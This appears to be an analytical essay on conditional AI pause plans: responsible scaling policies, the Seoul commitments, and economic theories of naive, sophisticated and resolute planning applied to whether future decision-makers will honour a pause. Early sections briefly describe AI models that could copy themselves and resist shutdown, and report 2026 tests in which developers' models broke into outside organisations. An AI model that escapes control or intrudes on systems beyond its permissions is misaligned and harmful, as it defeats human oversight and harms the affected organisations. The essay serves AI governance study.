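# Planning AI strategy on the expectation that future decision-makers will not pause

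## Conditional pause plans and who would carry them out

A conditional pause plan commits a developer to keep building more capable artificial intelligence now and to halt later if a stated warning sign appears. AI companies have written such plans for themselves since 2023, and governments have encouraged them to. The plans concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models at a given time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and China also has frontier developers. A model that put its maker at the frontier in 2023 would not do so now.

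A pause can apply to either of the two broad stages of a developer's work on a model. In training, the company runs an enormous amount of computation over data to produce the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In deployment, it lets people inside or outside the company use the model. The difference matters because some of the feared harms can happen before a product launch. For example, anyone who steals the weights can run the model and can probably train away its safety features.

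METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives two examples of those harms in its post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A model might guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon, or it might become able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles well enough that shutting it down would be impractical. In the weapons case, METR argued that a developer needs security strong enough to prevent theft before it is safe to build the model at all. Without that security, withholding the finished model from release would come too late.

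Protection of this kind may also be slow to arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that adequate security could take years to build and that nobody could predict when the scientific breakthroughs needed to keep advanced AI to its makers' intentions would come. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals, or something about as bad, between 10 and 90 per cent if very advanced AI came soon. The range is wide, but his argument requires only that the risk be too large to ignore. If nobody can speed up the protection, the remaining option is to adjust the pace of AI development. Karnofsky also noted that some people disagreed because they found the risks far-fetched, thought safety work would keep up (with help from more capable models), or cared more about the United States staying ahead.

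Events in 2026 gave the cautious side more support. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face, and within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. None of these incidents was the catastrophe that the plans address, but they bear on whether developers can keep their systems under control.

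A pause is a deliberate halt to training or deploying more capable AI systems, by one developer or by many. A slowdown, or pacing, is development that continues at a deliberately reduced speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. By these definitions, Anthropic paused deployment and slowed training. Amodei said that no safety or security risk had prompted the training delay, so it was not a conditional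 pause, which needs a trigger.

### The parts of a plan

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree to the same conditional pause plan, because development would halt only if tests showed the danger was real. METR made this case in 2023, with the proviso that the tests have to be accurate enough. The plan also depends on someone carrying out the halt.

Most plans have four parts: a trigger, the action it requires, the person or body that decides on that action, and an escape clause. The trigger is the test result, capability level or event that should set off the pause. The escape clause lets a developer set its commitment aside, for example if rivals do not stop. Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September of that year, has all four parts. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times and rewrote it in February 2026, so what follows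 describes the original version.

The trigger was a result on a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded levels from the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and placed its own model, Claude 2, at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it passed half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate without human help. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation that a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute between the trigger and the level that worried it, so a model that just missed the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next and, if the estimates held, still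 be below that level. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4 but promised to do so before it first trained a Level 3 model, which left the more serious triggers to whoever would be in charge by then.

If an alarm went off and the protections for the next level were ready, training would continue with those protections in force. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If they concluded that the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and call in the chief executive, the head of security and others to consider deleting them. Customers would keep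 the models they already had. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. A pause could be brief or open-ended, depending on how the company's own staff interpreted the alarm.

Authority to decide was divided. A Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, had to make sure Anthropic kept its commitments and report to the board each quarter. Changes to the policy required approval from the board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic had set up to help choose its directors. However, Anthropic's steps for responding to an alarm did not name an officer who had to give the order to stop.

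Anthropic included a narrow escape clause. The company could envisage "a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI itself would help in the defence. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

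METR suggested a much wider clause the same month, because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, which could leave the world worse off. The clause would let a developer continue scaling "in some scenarios" if it thought the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted its other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

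METR's worry is reasonable, and a company that stops alone may well achieve little. But in a competitive industry rivals normally keep going, and the developer that wants to continue also judges whether it has tried everything else. With such a clause, a company is in effect promising to stop if the others do too, or else to admit openly that it isn't stopping. It can also avoid a pause less visibly by amending the plan, since a board that can approve a policy can approve a weaker one. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewriting, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had let people form the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", though it had always been free to revise.

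### From one company to sixteen

The idea spread quickly. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in early 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likened a group of plans that included Google DeepMind's to a minimum viable product, to be tried out and then improved. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*,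 2024). Each company agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

That is a trigger and a required action, and the action is stronger than anything in METR's suggested clause. The other terms are looser. Each company set its own thresholds, with outside advice, and would judge for itself whether it had crossed them. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, but the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. Like Anthropic's first policy, they matter here because they show how the practice began, but they are no guide to what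 any company promises today.

### The planner and the person who acts

A conditional pause plan may have to be carried out years after it is made, possibly by different people. For example, Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol presided over the Seoul summit, but Sunak had lost office by July 2024, before the companies' safety frameworks were due at the next summit in early 2025, and Yoon was out by April 2025. The British announcement is now labelled as coming from a former government. Company managers also change. Nick Clegg, who welcomed the commitments on Meta's behalf, left the company at the start of 2025. These departures did not cancel any pledges, but the people who might have to act on those pledges may not have argued for them or staked their reputations on them.

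Investors change as well, and they bear much of the cost of a halt. Anthropic made its promise about finances in 2023, when it was a private company. On 19 November 2026 it went public in the largest such offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to KTVU. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the delays described above and called them costly. The new shareholders did not prevent them. But six weeks is much less to ask of shareholders than the indefinite pause METR had contemplated for the most dangerous capabilities, which nobody has yet asked them to accept.

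The difficulty can remain even when the planner and the later decision-maker are the same person, because that person may change their mind. Karnofsky, for example, pitched these policies in 2023 and loosened one in 2026, and he regards the change as learning.

How well someone can predict a later decision about whether to pause depends on their position. A company predicting its own conduct knows its finances, staff and private doubts, and it can change what it will do later, for instance by keeping enough money in reserve to survive a halt. It also has a motive to judge itself favourably. Amodei wrote, in a parenthesis, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. As a plan, the remark includes an action and a decision-maker, but the trigger is the company's own belief, with no test for when that belief is warranted. It is also a prediction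 about people who may not yet work there.

An outsider predicting a company's conduct, such as a researcher, a funder or a regulator, has much less information. METR hoped that adopting a good policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger. Outsiders have to judge that signal from published wording and past behaviour, and they cannot make the company's choice for it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal that companies admit embedded evaluators, third parties with access like an employee's, who could check whether a developer really follows the practices it claims. These evaluators could report on present practice with some authority, but they would know less about what a board will do when a test goes badly, since the board may not know either.

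A government predicting what its successor will do must also consider that the successor may have won office by opposing it. Karnofsky compared two imaginary American pauses in 2023. In one, the legislature passed a moratorium, with broad public support, on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day. The other rested on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn. He guessed that the legislated pause would be good and the other bad, but had little confidence in either guess. Both had weak enforcement, at least at first, and neither restricted chip production or the development of better algorithms. They differed largely in whether the pause could be expected to outlast the people who began it. He thought a short pause might do harm if methods and hardware kept improving during it, and companies then progressed faster than they would have without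 any pause.

A company, an outsider and a government know and control different things, but each has to act before the condition for a pause is met and before anyone can see whether the pause happens. What should each do now if the pause may not happen?

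## Three ways to plan when a later choice may go wrong

A developer that scales now and plans to pause later is relying on a choice it has not yet made. Philosophers and economists call this a problem of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes such problems as ones in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Its examples include addiction and environmental destruction.

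The theory began with household spending. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who has a fixed sum to spend over some years and chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that a consumer who is free to reconsider will generally not keep to the plan, even if nothing surprising happens. People give a benefit less weight the further off it is, and benefits get closer as time passes. The consumer will keep confirming the original plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every extra period of delay, as it would at a constant rate of interest.

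A developer can abandon its own plan without learning anything new or changing the formula it uses to value outcomes. Suppose it can release a model in month three and gain 6, or hold the model back and avoid a loss of 10 in month five. It divides the value of each outcome by one plus the number of months until that outcome arrives, a simple formula for people's impatience. Today the release is worth 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, and holding back is worth 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so the developer plans to hold back. In month three, the release is worth 6 and holding back is worth 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so it releases the model. If it had instead taken off 10 per cent for each month of delay, holding back would have been worth more on both dates.

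Strotz called a person who does not notice this conflict a spendthrift. Later writers say "naive". A naive planner chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes that it will happen. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses a definition from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which a naive agent expects its future self to value the options as its present self does.

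Strotz wrote that a person who does notice can respond in one of two ways. One is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalize a later option. His examples include savings clubs, insurance policies with poor returns, and his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. His epigraph is from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus orders his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

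Strotz thought that people who were certain about the future would always prefer to precommit. He argued that people do not precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. This reason is fairly strong for AI, because a developer that permanently gives up the ability to train larger models cannot get it back if the danger turns out to be small.

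The other response is to reject any plan one will not carry out and choose the best of the rest. Strotz called this consistent planning. Most writers now call it sophisticated planning, following the economist Peter Hammond's 1976 work on the problem.

### The potential addict

Hammond reduced the problem to a person's decision about whether to try an addictive drug, an example that Lotito sets out in full in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The person would most like to take the drug while it is harmless and then stop. Their second preference is not to take it at all, and their last is to become an addict and seriously damage their health. The person is certain that anyone who starts will become addicted, and an addict prefers continuing to stopping. The person first chooses whether to start and then, having started, whether to stop.

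A naive planner starts, intending to stop, but at the second choice prefers to continue and so ends up with the outcome they originally ranked last. A sophisticated planner thinks about the second choice before making the first. Knowing that an addict will not stop, this planner rules out "take it and then stop," compares abstaining with addiction, and abstains.

The philosopher Edward McClennen formalised another approach, resolute planning, in a 1990 book. A resolute planner adopts a plan and carries it out because they adopted it, even when another choice looks better at the time. McClennen, quoted by Lotito, writes that such a person treats the first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". In Hammond's example, this planner takes the drug, reaches the point where continuing is more attractive, and stops anyway. Of the three planners, only the resolute one gets the outcome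 they all wanted at the start.

The choices in a conditional pause plan have the same structure. Taking the drug and then stopping corresponds to scaling up AI and then pausing. Abstaining corresponds to stopping now, and becoming an addict corresponds to continuing to scale after the trigger. Scaling, like the drug, can make it harder to stop, because a developer that continues gains customers, shareholders and expensive data centres. The parallel is inexact in two ways. Hammond's person knows that addiction will follow, but a developer that keeps scaling may still pause. A developer may also find that its systems are safe enough to need no pause, whereas the drug user always has to stop to stay healthy.

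In the abstract of the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond calls the choices of both naive and sophisticated planners "incoherent" because they do not correspond to any ranking of the outcomes. In the drug example, the sophisticated planner abstains if addiction is possible but would take the drug if addiction were impossible, say because the drug runs out after a week. The possibility of addiction determines the choice even though the planner never wants or chooses addiction. Similarly, a cautious AI developer might stop now only because it could later scale on, and would willingly continue for a while if something reliable removed that possibility. Its decision to stop now would then be weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks the next model is.

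### Changed preferences, new information and promises that others do not believe

Developers and governments can abandon a pause plan for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Changed preferences are time inconsistency in the strict sense. Examples are the developer that means to hold its model back and then releases it in month three, and a government that promises a halt and then loses office to a party that cares more about growth. Strotz saw that much the same problem arises whether one person's preferences change or a different person takes over. He imagined a family in which the eldest brother divides the yearly income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each brother knows that his successor will favour different people, so he can set up an irrevocable trust or be especially generous to his favourites while he has the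 power.

New information can justify dropping a plan. Lotito, following McClennen, requires people to carry out their plans only in the absence of new information or involuntary error. Suppose a test indicates that a model can help make biological weapons, the developer pauses, and its staff then discover that the test answers had leaked into the training data. It would then be sensible to resume, and whoever wrote the plan would agree. But evidence that a model is dangerous cannot excuse a developer from pausing, because the plan was written for that case. A full plan in Lotito's sense specifies a choice for every possible chance event. Real plans fall short of this, and Hammond later acknowledged that "not all eventualities can be foreseen".

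A rough way to tell learning from a change in preferences is to ask whether the original planner, shown today's evidence, would also have dropped the plan. If so, the evidence explains the change, and if not, the planner's preferences have changed. But the person answering has usually already changed their mind, and a change in preferences can feel like learning. Karnofsky may be right that he learned something between 2023 and 2026, but his saying so doesn't settle the question.

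The remaining case is a threat or promise that others do not believe. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where society would prefer to have no houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so people build and the army engineers construct the dams. The government's aims never change, and at each date it weighs the entire future correctly. It fails because other people anticipate what it will do. The argument requires only that people can partly predict policy. The paper's remedy in this case is a law against building on the plain.

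The same thing could happen with a pause. A government announces that it will halt training of any model that passes a certain danger level. Developers doubt that it will do so once pension funds own their shares and hospitals run on their software, so they keep building, and investors and hospitals keep buying. By the time a model passes the level, a halt has become so expensive that the government lets training continue. Economists use the same term for this case and for Strotz's consumer, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. The 2004 Nobel Prize committee, which honoured Kydland and Prescott partly for their 1977 article, described the article's insight as one about time consistency.

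How to plan for a bad later choice depends on why it may go wrong. Removing the later option helps if the planner fears a change of preferences, but does harm if the planner expects to learn something important before then. A pause plan has to deal with both, so a developer that binds itself tightly enough to resist temptation may also be unable to correct a faulty test. If the problem is that others don't believe the plan will be carried out, even a government that never wavers still has to convince them that it won't.

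### Knowing about the problem and underestimating it

Most people predict their future conduct imperfectly but are not wholly naive about it. O'Donoghue and Rabin called this partial naivety, in which people know that they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. They measured the problem with β, the weight a person gives to anything later than today. Someone with a β of 0.7 weighs a cost tomorrow at 70 per cent of the same cost today. A sophisticated person knows their own β, a naive person believes it will be 1 from tomorrow on, and a partially naive person expects a value between their true β and 1.

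*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) analyses an agent that faces an immediate cost for stopping and a final deadline. If the immediate cost is large enough, the naive agent puts off stopping until the deadline. Suppose that stopping costs 10 today, that each period of delay adds 4, and that β is 0.7. Stopping next period seems to cost 70 per cent of 14, or 9.8, so the agent waits. It makes the same comparison each period and keeps waiting. If the deadline is ten periods away, the total cost is 50. A developer that always wants to release one more model before it pauses is in a similar position.

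The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. If it sees that its next self would also wait, it counts the cost of waiting as 70 per cent of 18, or 12.6, and stops at once. It therefore never delays by more than one period. An almost sophisticated agent does much worse. If its β is 0.70 but it believes that β will be 0.72 from tomorrow, it predicts that tomorrow's self will count the cost of waiting as 72 per cent of 14, or 10.08, find this slightly too high, and stop. So it waits today, makes the same mistake each day until the deadline, and incurs the full cost of 50.

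That cliff edge appears in more general models too. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) reports a "surprisingly sharp transition in performance" as the agent's belief about its own bias varies. The boundary lies exactly at full sophistication, where the agent judges its bias correctly. A company can therefore be aware of the danger, and publish frank essays about commercial pressure, yet still postpone its pause indefinitely if it thinks the pressure will be a little weaker next time.

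The economist Le Yaouanq defines naivety more broadly, as systematically underestimating how often one will deviate from what one now wants. He also shows how to detect it from behaviour, since sophisticated people choose exactly the commitments they need. His definition suits pause plans, where the important number is the chance that someone will deviate.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to decide today whether to stop or to wait. Waiting means continuing to scale and pausing only if the trigger occurs. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what their makers intend, will prove hard with probability 0.3. If it proves easy, development continues and the outcome is worth 100. If it proves hard, pausing is worth 80 and continuing is worth 20. Stopping now is worth 82 either way. These numbers are invented only to show how the parts of the decision fit together.

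The honouring probability, q, is the chance that the decision-maker carries out the pause if its trigger occurs. The possible results are these:

| What happens | Probability if the developer waits | Value to today's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy and development continues | 0.7 | 100 |
| Alignment is hard and the developer pauses | 0.3 × q | 80 |
| Alignment is hard and the developer does not pause | 0.3 × (1 − q) | 20 |

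Backward induction means starting with the last choice and working towards the first. The last choice arises only if alignment proves hard. Today's planner would pause then, because pausing is worth 80 and not pausing is worth 20. But someone else may be choosing by then, or the planner's views may have changed. With probability q, a cautious person will be in charge and will pause. Otherwise, someone with other priorities will be in charge and won't. Reaching this point is therefore worth 80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q.

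The step before it is chance. With probability 0.7 alignment is easy and the outcome is worth 100, and with probability 0.3 the developer arrives at the choice just described. Waiting is therefore worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (20 + 60q) = 76 + 18q.

The planner can now compare this with the 82 from stopping. A naive planner assumes the pause will happen, sets q at 1, gets 94, and waits. A sophisticated planner estimates q and waits only if 76 + 18q is greater than 82, which means q must be above one third. If q is 0.5, waiting is worth 85 and is the better choice. If q is 0.2, waiting is worth 79.6, so stopping is better.

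Partial naivety matters here only if it moves the planner's estimate of q across the threshold. A planner who believes that q is 0.5 when it is really 0.2 wrongly waits, expecting 85 but getting 79.6 on average. A planner who believes that q is 0.95 when it is 0.6 is right to wait, but overestimates the result. Small errors matter less here than in the stopping problem with the deadline, where they recur every period. A real developer probably faces a mix of the two problems, since it can reconsider with each new model.

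The threshold also depends heavily on how hard one expects alignment to be. With the other numbers unchanged, if the chance that alignment is hard is below 22.5 per cent, waiting is better even when a pause is certain not to happen. If that chance is above 90 per cent, stopping is better even when the pause is certain. Between those values, the better choice depends on q. At 50 per cent, for example, waiting is better only if q is above 73 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about whether companies keep their promises and still disagree about stopping now.

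It is common to treat q as uncertainty about who will be in charge. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models a researcher who gathers information before making a decision, possibly with different preferences by then, and notes that the model could equally describe a researcher who does not know which of several people will decide. A sophisticated researcher may deliberately avoid learning about something that the later decision-maker would weigh differently. If planners reasoned this way, a plan triggered by a test could fail because they might prefer not to run the test.

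### For and against resolute planning

In the example, a planner who is certain to carry out the pause gets 94, while a sophisticated planner whose q is below one third settles for 82. McClennen's case for resolute planning rests on gaps like this. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he objected that the standard theory of rational choice lets people treat a rule only as a "maxim", advice that they may set aside, and so leaves them with a second-best outcome. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* includes cases in which a sophisticated agent collects an exponentially small fraction of the reward it could have had.

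McClennen also answered the complaint that resolute people let the past dictate to the present. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes him as saying that a person can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Suppose the later chief executive of a developer would most like to keep scaling, but would rather pause a large and successful company than run one that had stopped years earlier. If everyone can foresee that the pause will not happen, the cautious planner stops at the start, and the later chief executive gets the outcome they like least. Both would do better under a plan to wait and then pause. The later executive therefore has some reason to keep a bargain that has already benefited them.

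A weak point in the argument is that the benefit has already been gained by the time the pause is due. Strotz wrote that obeying a plan merely because it was once the best is "not rational" if it is no longer the best. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* also raises the question of whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. The sophisticated solution does not depend on willpower, because the person choosing at each stage does what they want to do at that stage.

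There is some evidence that people can plan resolutely. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, gave subjects a series of linked decisions about a sum of money and found that the majority were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive or myopic. That is more resolute planning than Strotz's picture of binges and broken resolutions would suggest. But it is weak evidence about a chief executive who has to forgo billions of dollars, because each subject made the whole series of decisions and only laboratory sums were at stake.

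People also disagree, more deeply, about whose judgment should prevail. In Hammond's example almost everyone sides with the person who has not yet taken the drug. It is less obvious that a company's board in 2023 had better judgment than its board in 2026, or that a government has any right to bind the one that voters chose to replace it. Strotz thought that appealing to what the person wants has no meaning here, because over time one individual is really many. But he would trust a person to decide today how to divide spending between saving and consumption starting a couple of years from now, provided that the decision covered no near date and the person was not ignorant of future facts. Deciding that far ahead removes the temptation, which supports writing the rules for a pause well before one is due. Strotz's condition about ignorance weakens that support considerably, because the people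 who write such rules know little about the models the rules will cover.

Resolute planning seems defensible, on balance, when the planner's preferences change in a way they foresaw and did not endorse. It is much harder to defend when the planner discovers something unexpected, and McClennen did not ask planners to be resolute in that case. The practical difficulty is that the person who has to tell these cases apart at the time would rather not pause.

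### Whether an organisation can be resolute

The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that acting on an earlier commitment requires memory and the ability to evaluate things consistently. An organisation has files instead of memory, and its standards can shift when new people apply them. Anthropic's original policy let staff replace a test they thought too cautious, so the company could have evaluated the same model differently from one month to the next.

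The cooperative argument for keeping a resolution also weakens when the company's leaders or shareholders change. A chief executive who scaled up the company and benefited from doing so can at least recognise a later pause as part of a bargain they made. A successor made no such bargain, and the directors may have hired them to take a different approach. Shareholders who bought at the market price after a listing have the strongest complaint, because they paid in full for the growth that came from delaying the pause and so do not owe the pause in return.

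Organisations do keep promises their present leaders never made. Companies repay debts that earlier managers took on, and officials apply laws they would have voted against. Courts enforce the debts, so repaying them is really precommitment. The officials come closer to what McClennen had in mind when he wrote about constitutions, whose benefits depend on people treating the rules as real constraints. Officials can seldom change the law they apply, though. A developer's safety officer, who has to follow the policy as it stands, may be just as resolute. But the board can amend the policy and has no rule above it, so any resolve has to come from the directors themselves.

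Kydland and Prescott made a similar point about governments, arguing that consistent policies give disappointing results because no mechanism induces future policymakers to consider how their choices affect what people decide today. A company or a government can select successors who share its views, write down its reasons and teach newcomers to respect them. These steps may raise q, but they don't make it equal to 1, so a developer would be mistaken to treat its own resolve as certain in the calculation. Whether it may morally treat its own future failure as a given is a separate question.

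Outsiders have a harder time telling a naive developer from a resolute one, because both begin by waiting. The difference becomes visible only when the trigger occurs, which is late to find out. Le Yaouanq's link between self-knowledge and commitment offers a partial clue before then. A developer that is sure it will pause gives up little by making the pause binding, so refusing to do so is some evidence that it is less sure than it sounds. This evidence is not strong, because the developer may only want to stay free to respond to a faulty test. Strotz himself used this wish for flexibility to explain why people so seldom bind themselves in advance.

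## How likely it is that a later decision-maker will pause

The worked example assumed that the honouring probability, q, was known, but a real planner has to estimate it from the pressures on whoever is in charge when the trigger occurs. Since the summer of 2026, planners can also use evidence from a handful of actual pauses.

### Why a pause may not come

A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by betraying the other although both would be better off if neither did. Parties in that position can escape it if they find a way to trust each other, but a company that would rather race than see everybody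 stop has no reason to look for one.

How much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing depends on how far apart the competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese models. A year-long pause would use up both leads, unless others paused too.

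RogerDearnaley, a commenter under the same post, put numbers on this reasoning. Someone who thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if their own company builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does, will think stopping alone is a bad bet. This holds however much the remaining 20 per cent frightens them. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the person's opinion of their own company, and every developer can think the same of itself.

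Whether a rival's progress counts as new information depends on what the original plan said about rivals. METR foresaw the problem in 2023 and wrote an escape clause for it, so a developer that had adopted the clause could invoke it without changing its mind. Anthropic's 2023 policy, however, said in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. If its drafters meant what they wrote, they would have paused even with a competitor racing ahead. A later refusal to pause for that reason would be a change in preferences, even though the competitor's progress is a fact about the world.

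Competitors also affect how much a pause is worth. In the worked example, pausing was worth 80 if alignment proved hard. If competitors carried on and a lone pause were worth only 40, waiting would be worth at most 82 even to a developer certain to pause, which is no better than stopping today. But stopping today would also be worth less if competitors carried on, so the comparison depends on how far the developer would fall behind by stopping now and by pausing later.

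Unclear evidence may also keep decision-makers from pausing. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot show convincingly that it is high. Anthropic has been in this zone since May 2025, when it switched on its Level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave novices little help in making chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

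Anthropic could act on doubt alone in that case because the protections were far less burdensome than a halt. If a pause is proposed, anyone who wants to continue can point out that the danger is unproven. Karnofsky expects the grey zone to last a long time and thinks outsiders would mostly see a company that paused alone during it as "crying wolf".

Information is scarce in the grey zone, so a decision-maker who carries on may honestly find the evidence too weak, but the uncertainty can also hide a change in preferences. Under the 2023 policy, an alarm without adequate protections stopped training until staff had explained the alarm, so the burden of proof lay on those who wanted to continue. A company that waits for proof of danger has shifted that burden to those who want to pause, though no new fact requires it to. Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare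 that its models lacked the dangerous abilities, which would have prevented an alarm. A developer can also avoid alarms by relaxing its thresholds a little at each revision, so that no single change looks like a broken promise.

A halt becomes harder to afford as a company grows, because it still has to pay for its staff and data centres. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". A long unilateral pause does badly by that standard, since the company bears the whole cost and the benefit is small unless others follow. But Anthropic foresaw this cost, and promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. A later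 board that found the cost too high would therefore have changed its preferences in Strotz's sense.

Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

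Some observers suspect that talk of pausing helps a company's share price. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that in June Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed for a listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. If restraint does attract investors, a listing could make brief, well-publicised pauses more likely without making a long pause more likely.

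A government could make rivals stop as well, which would answer the main objection to pausing. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and that they will much more readily require what companies already do. This is circular, because companies will not pause without a law that binds everybody, and legislators are reluctant to require something that no company does. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination among the companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, according to The Indian Express.

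Some entrepreneurs oppose such laws outright. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objected that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials with the power to shut AI down. He also argued that rules for frontier developers would let established companies keep newcomers out. A government that agrees with him has not reversed its position, because it never shared the planner's aims. For estimating q, it is like the next brother in Strotz's family, who inherits the decision and has different favourites.

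### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, conclude that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. For more dangerous models, Anthropic used to require security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. It now recommends that level of security to the whole industry instead. The company also no longer promises to produce a written case that the risks are acceptable before it passes its threshold for AI that can do AI research.

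The old commitment was already weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund recount that the second version of the policy widened the narrow emergency clause of 2023. It let Anthropic relax its strict protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the American government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from looser protections and will tighten them if other developers tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

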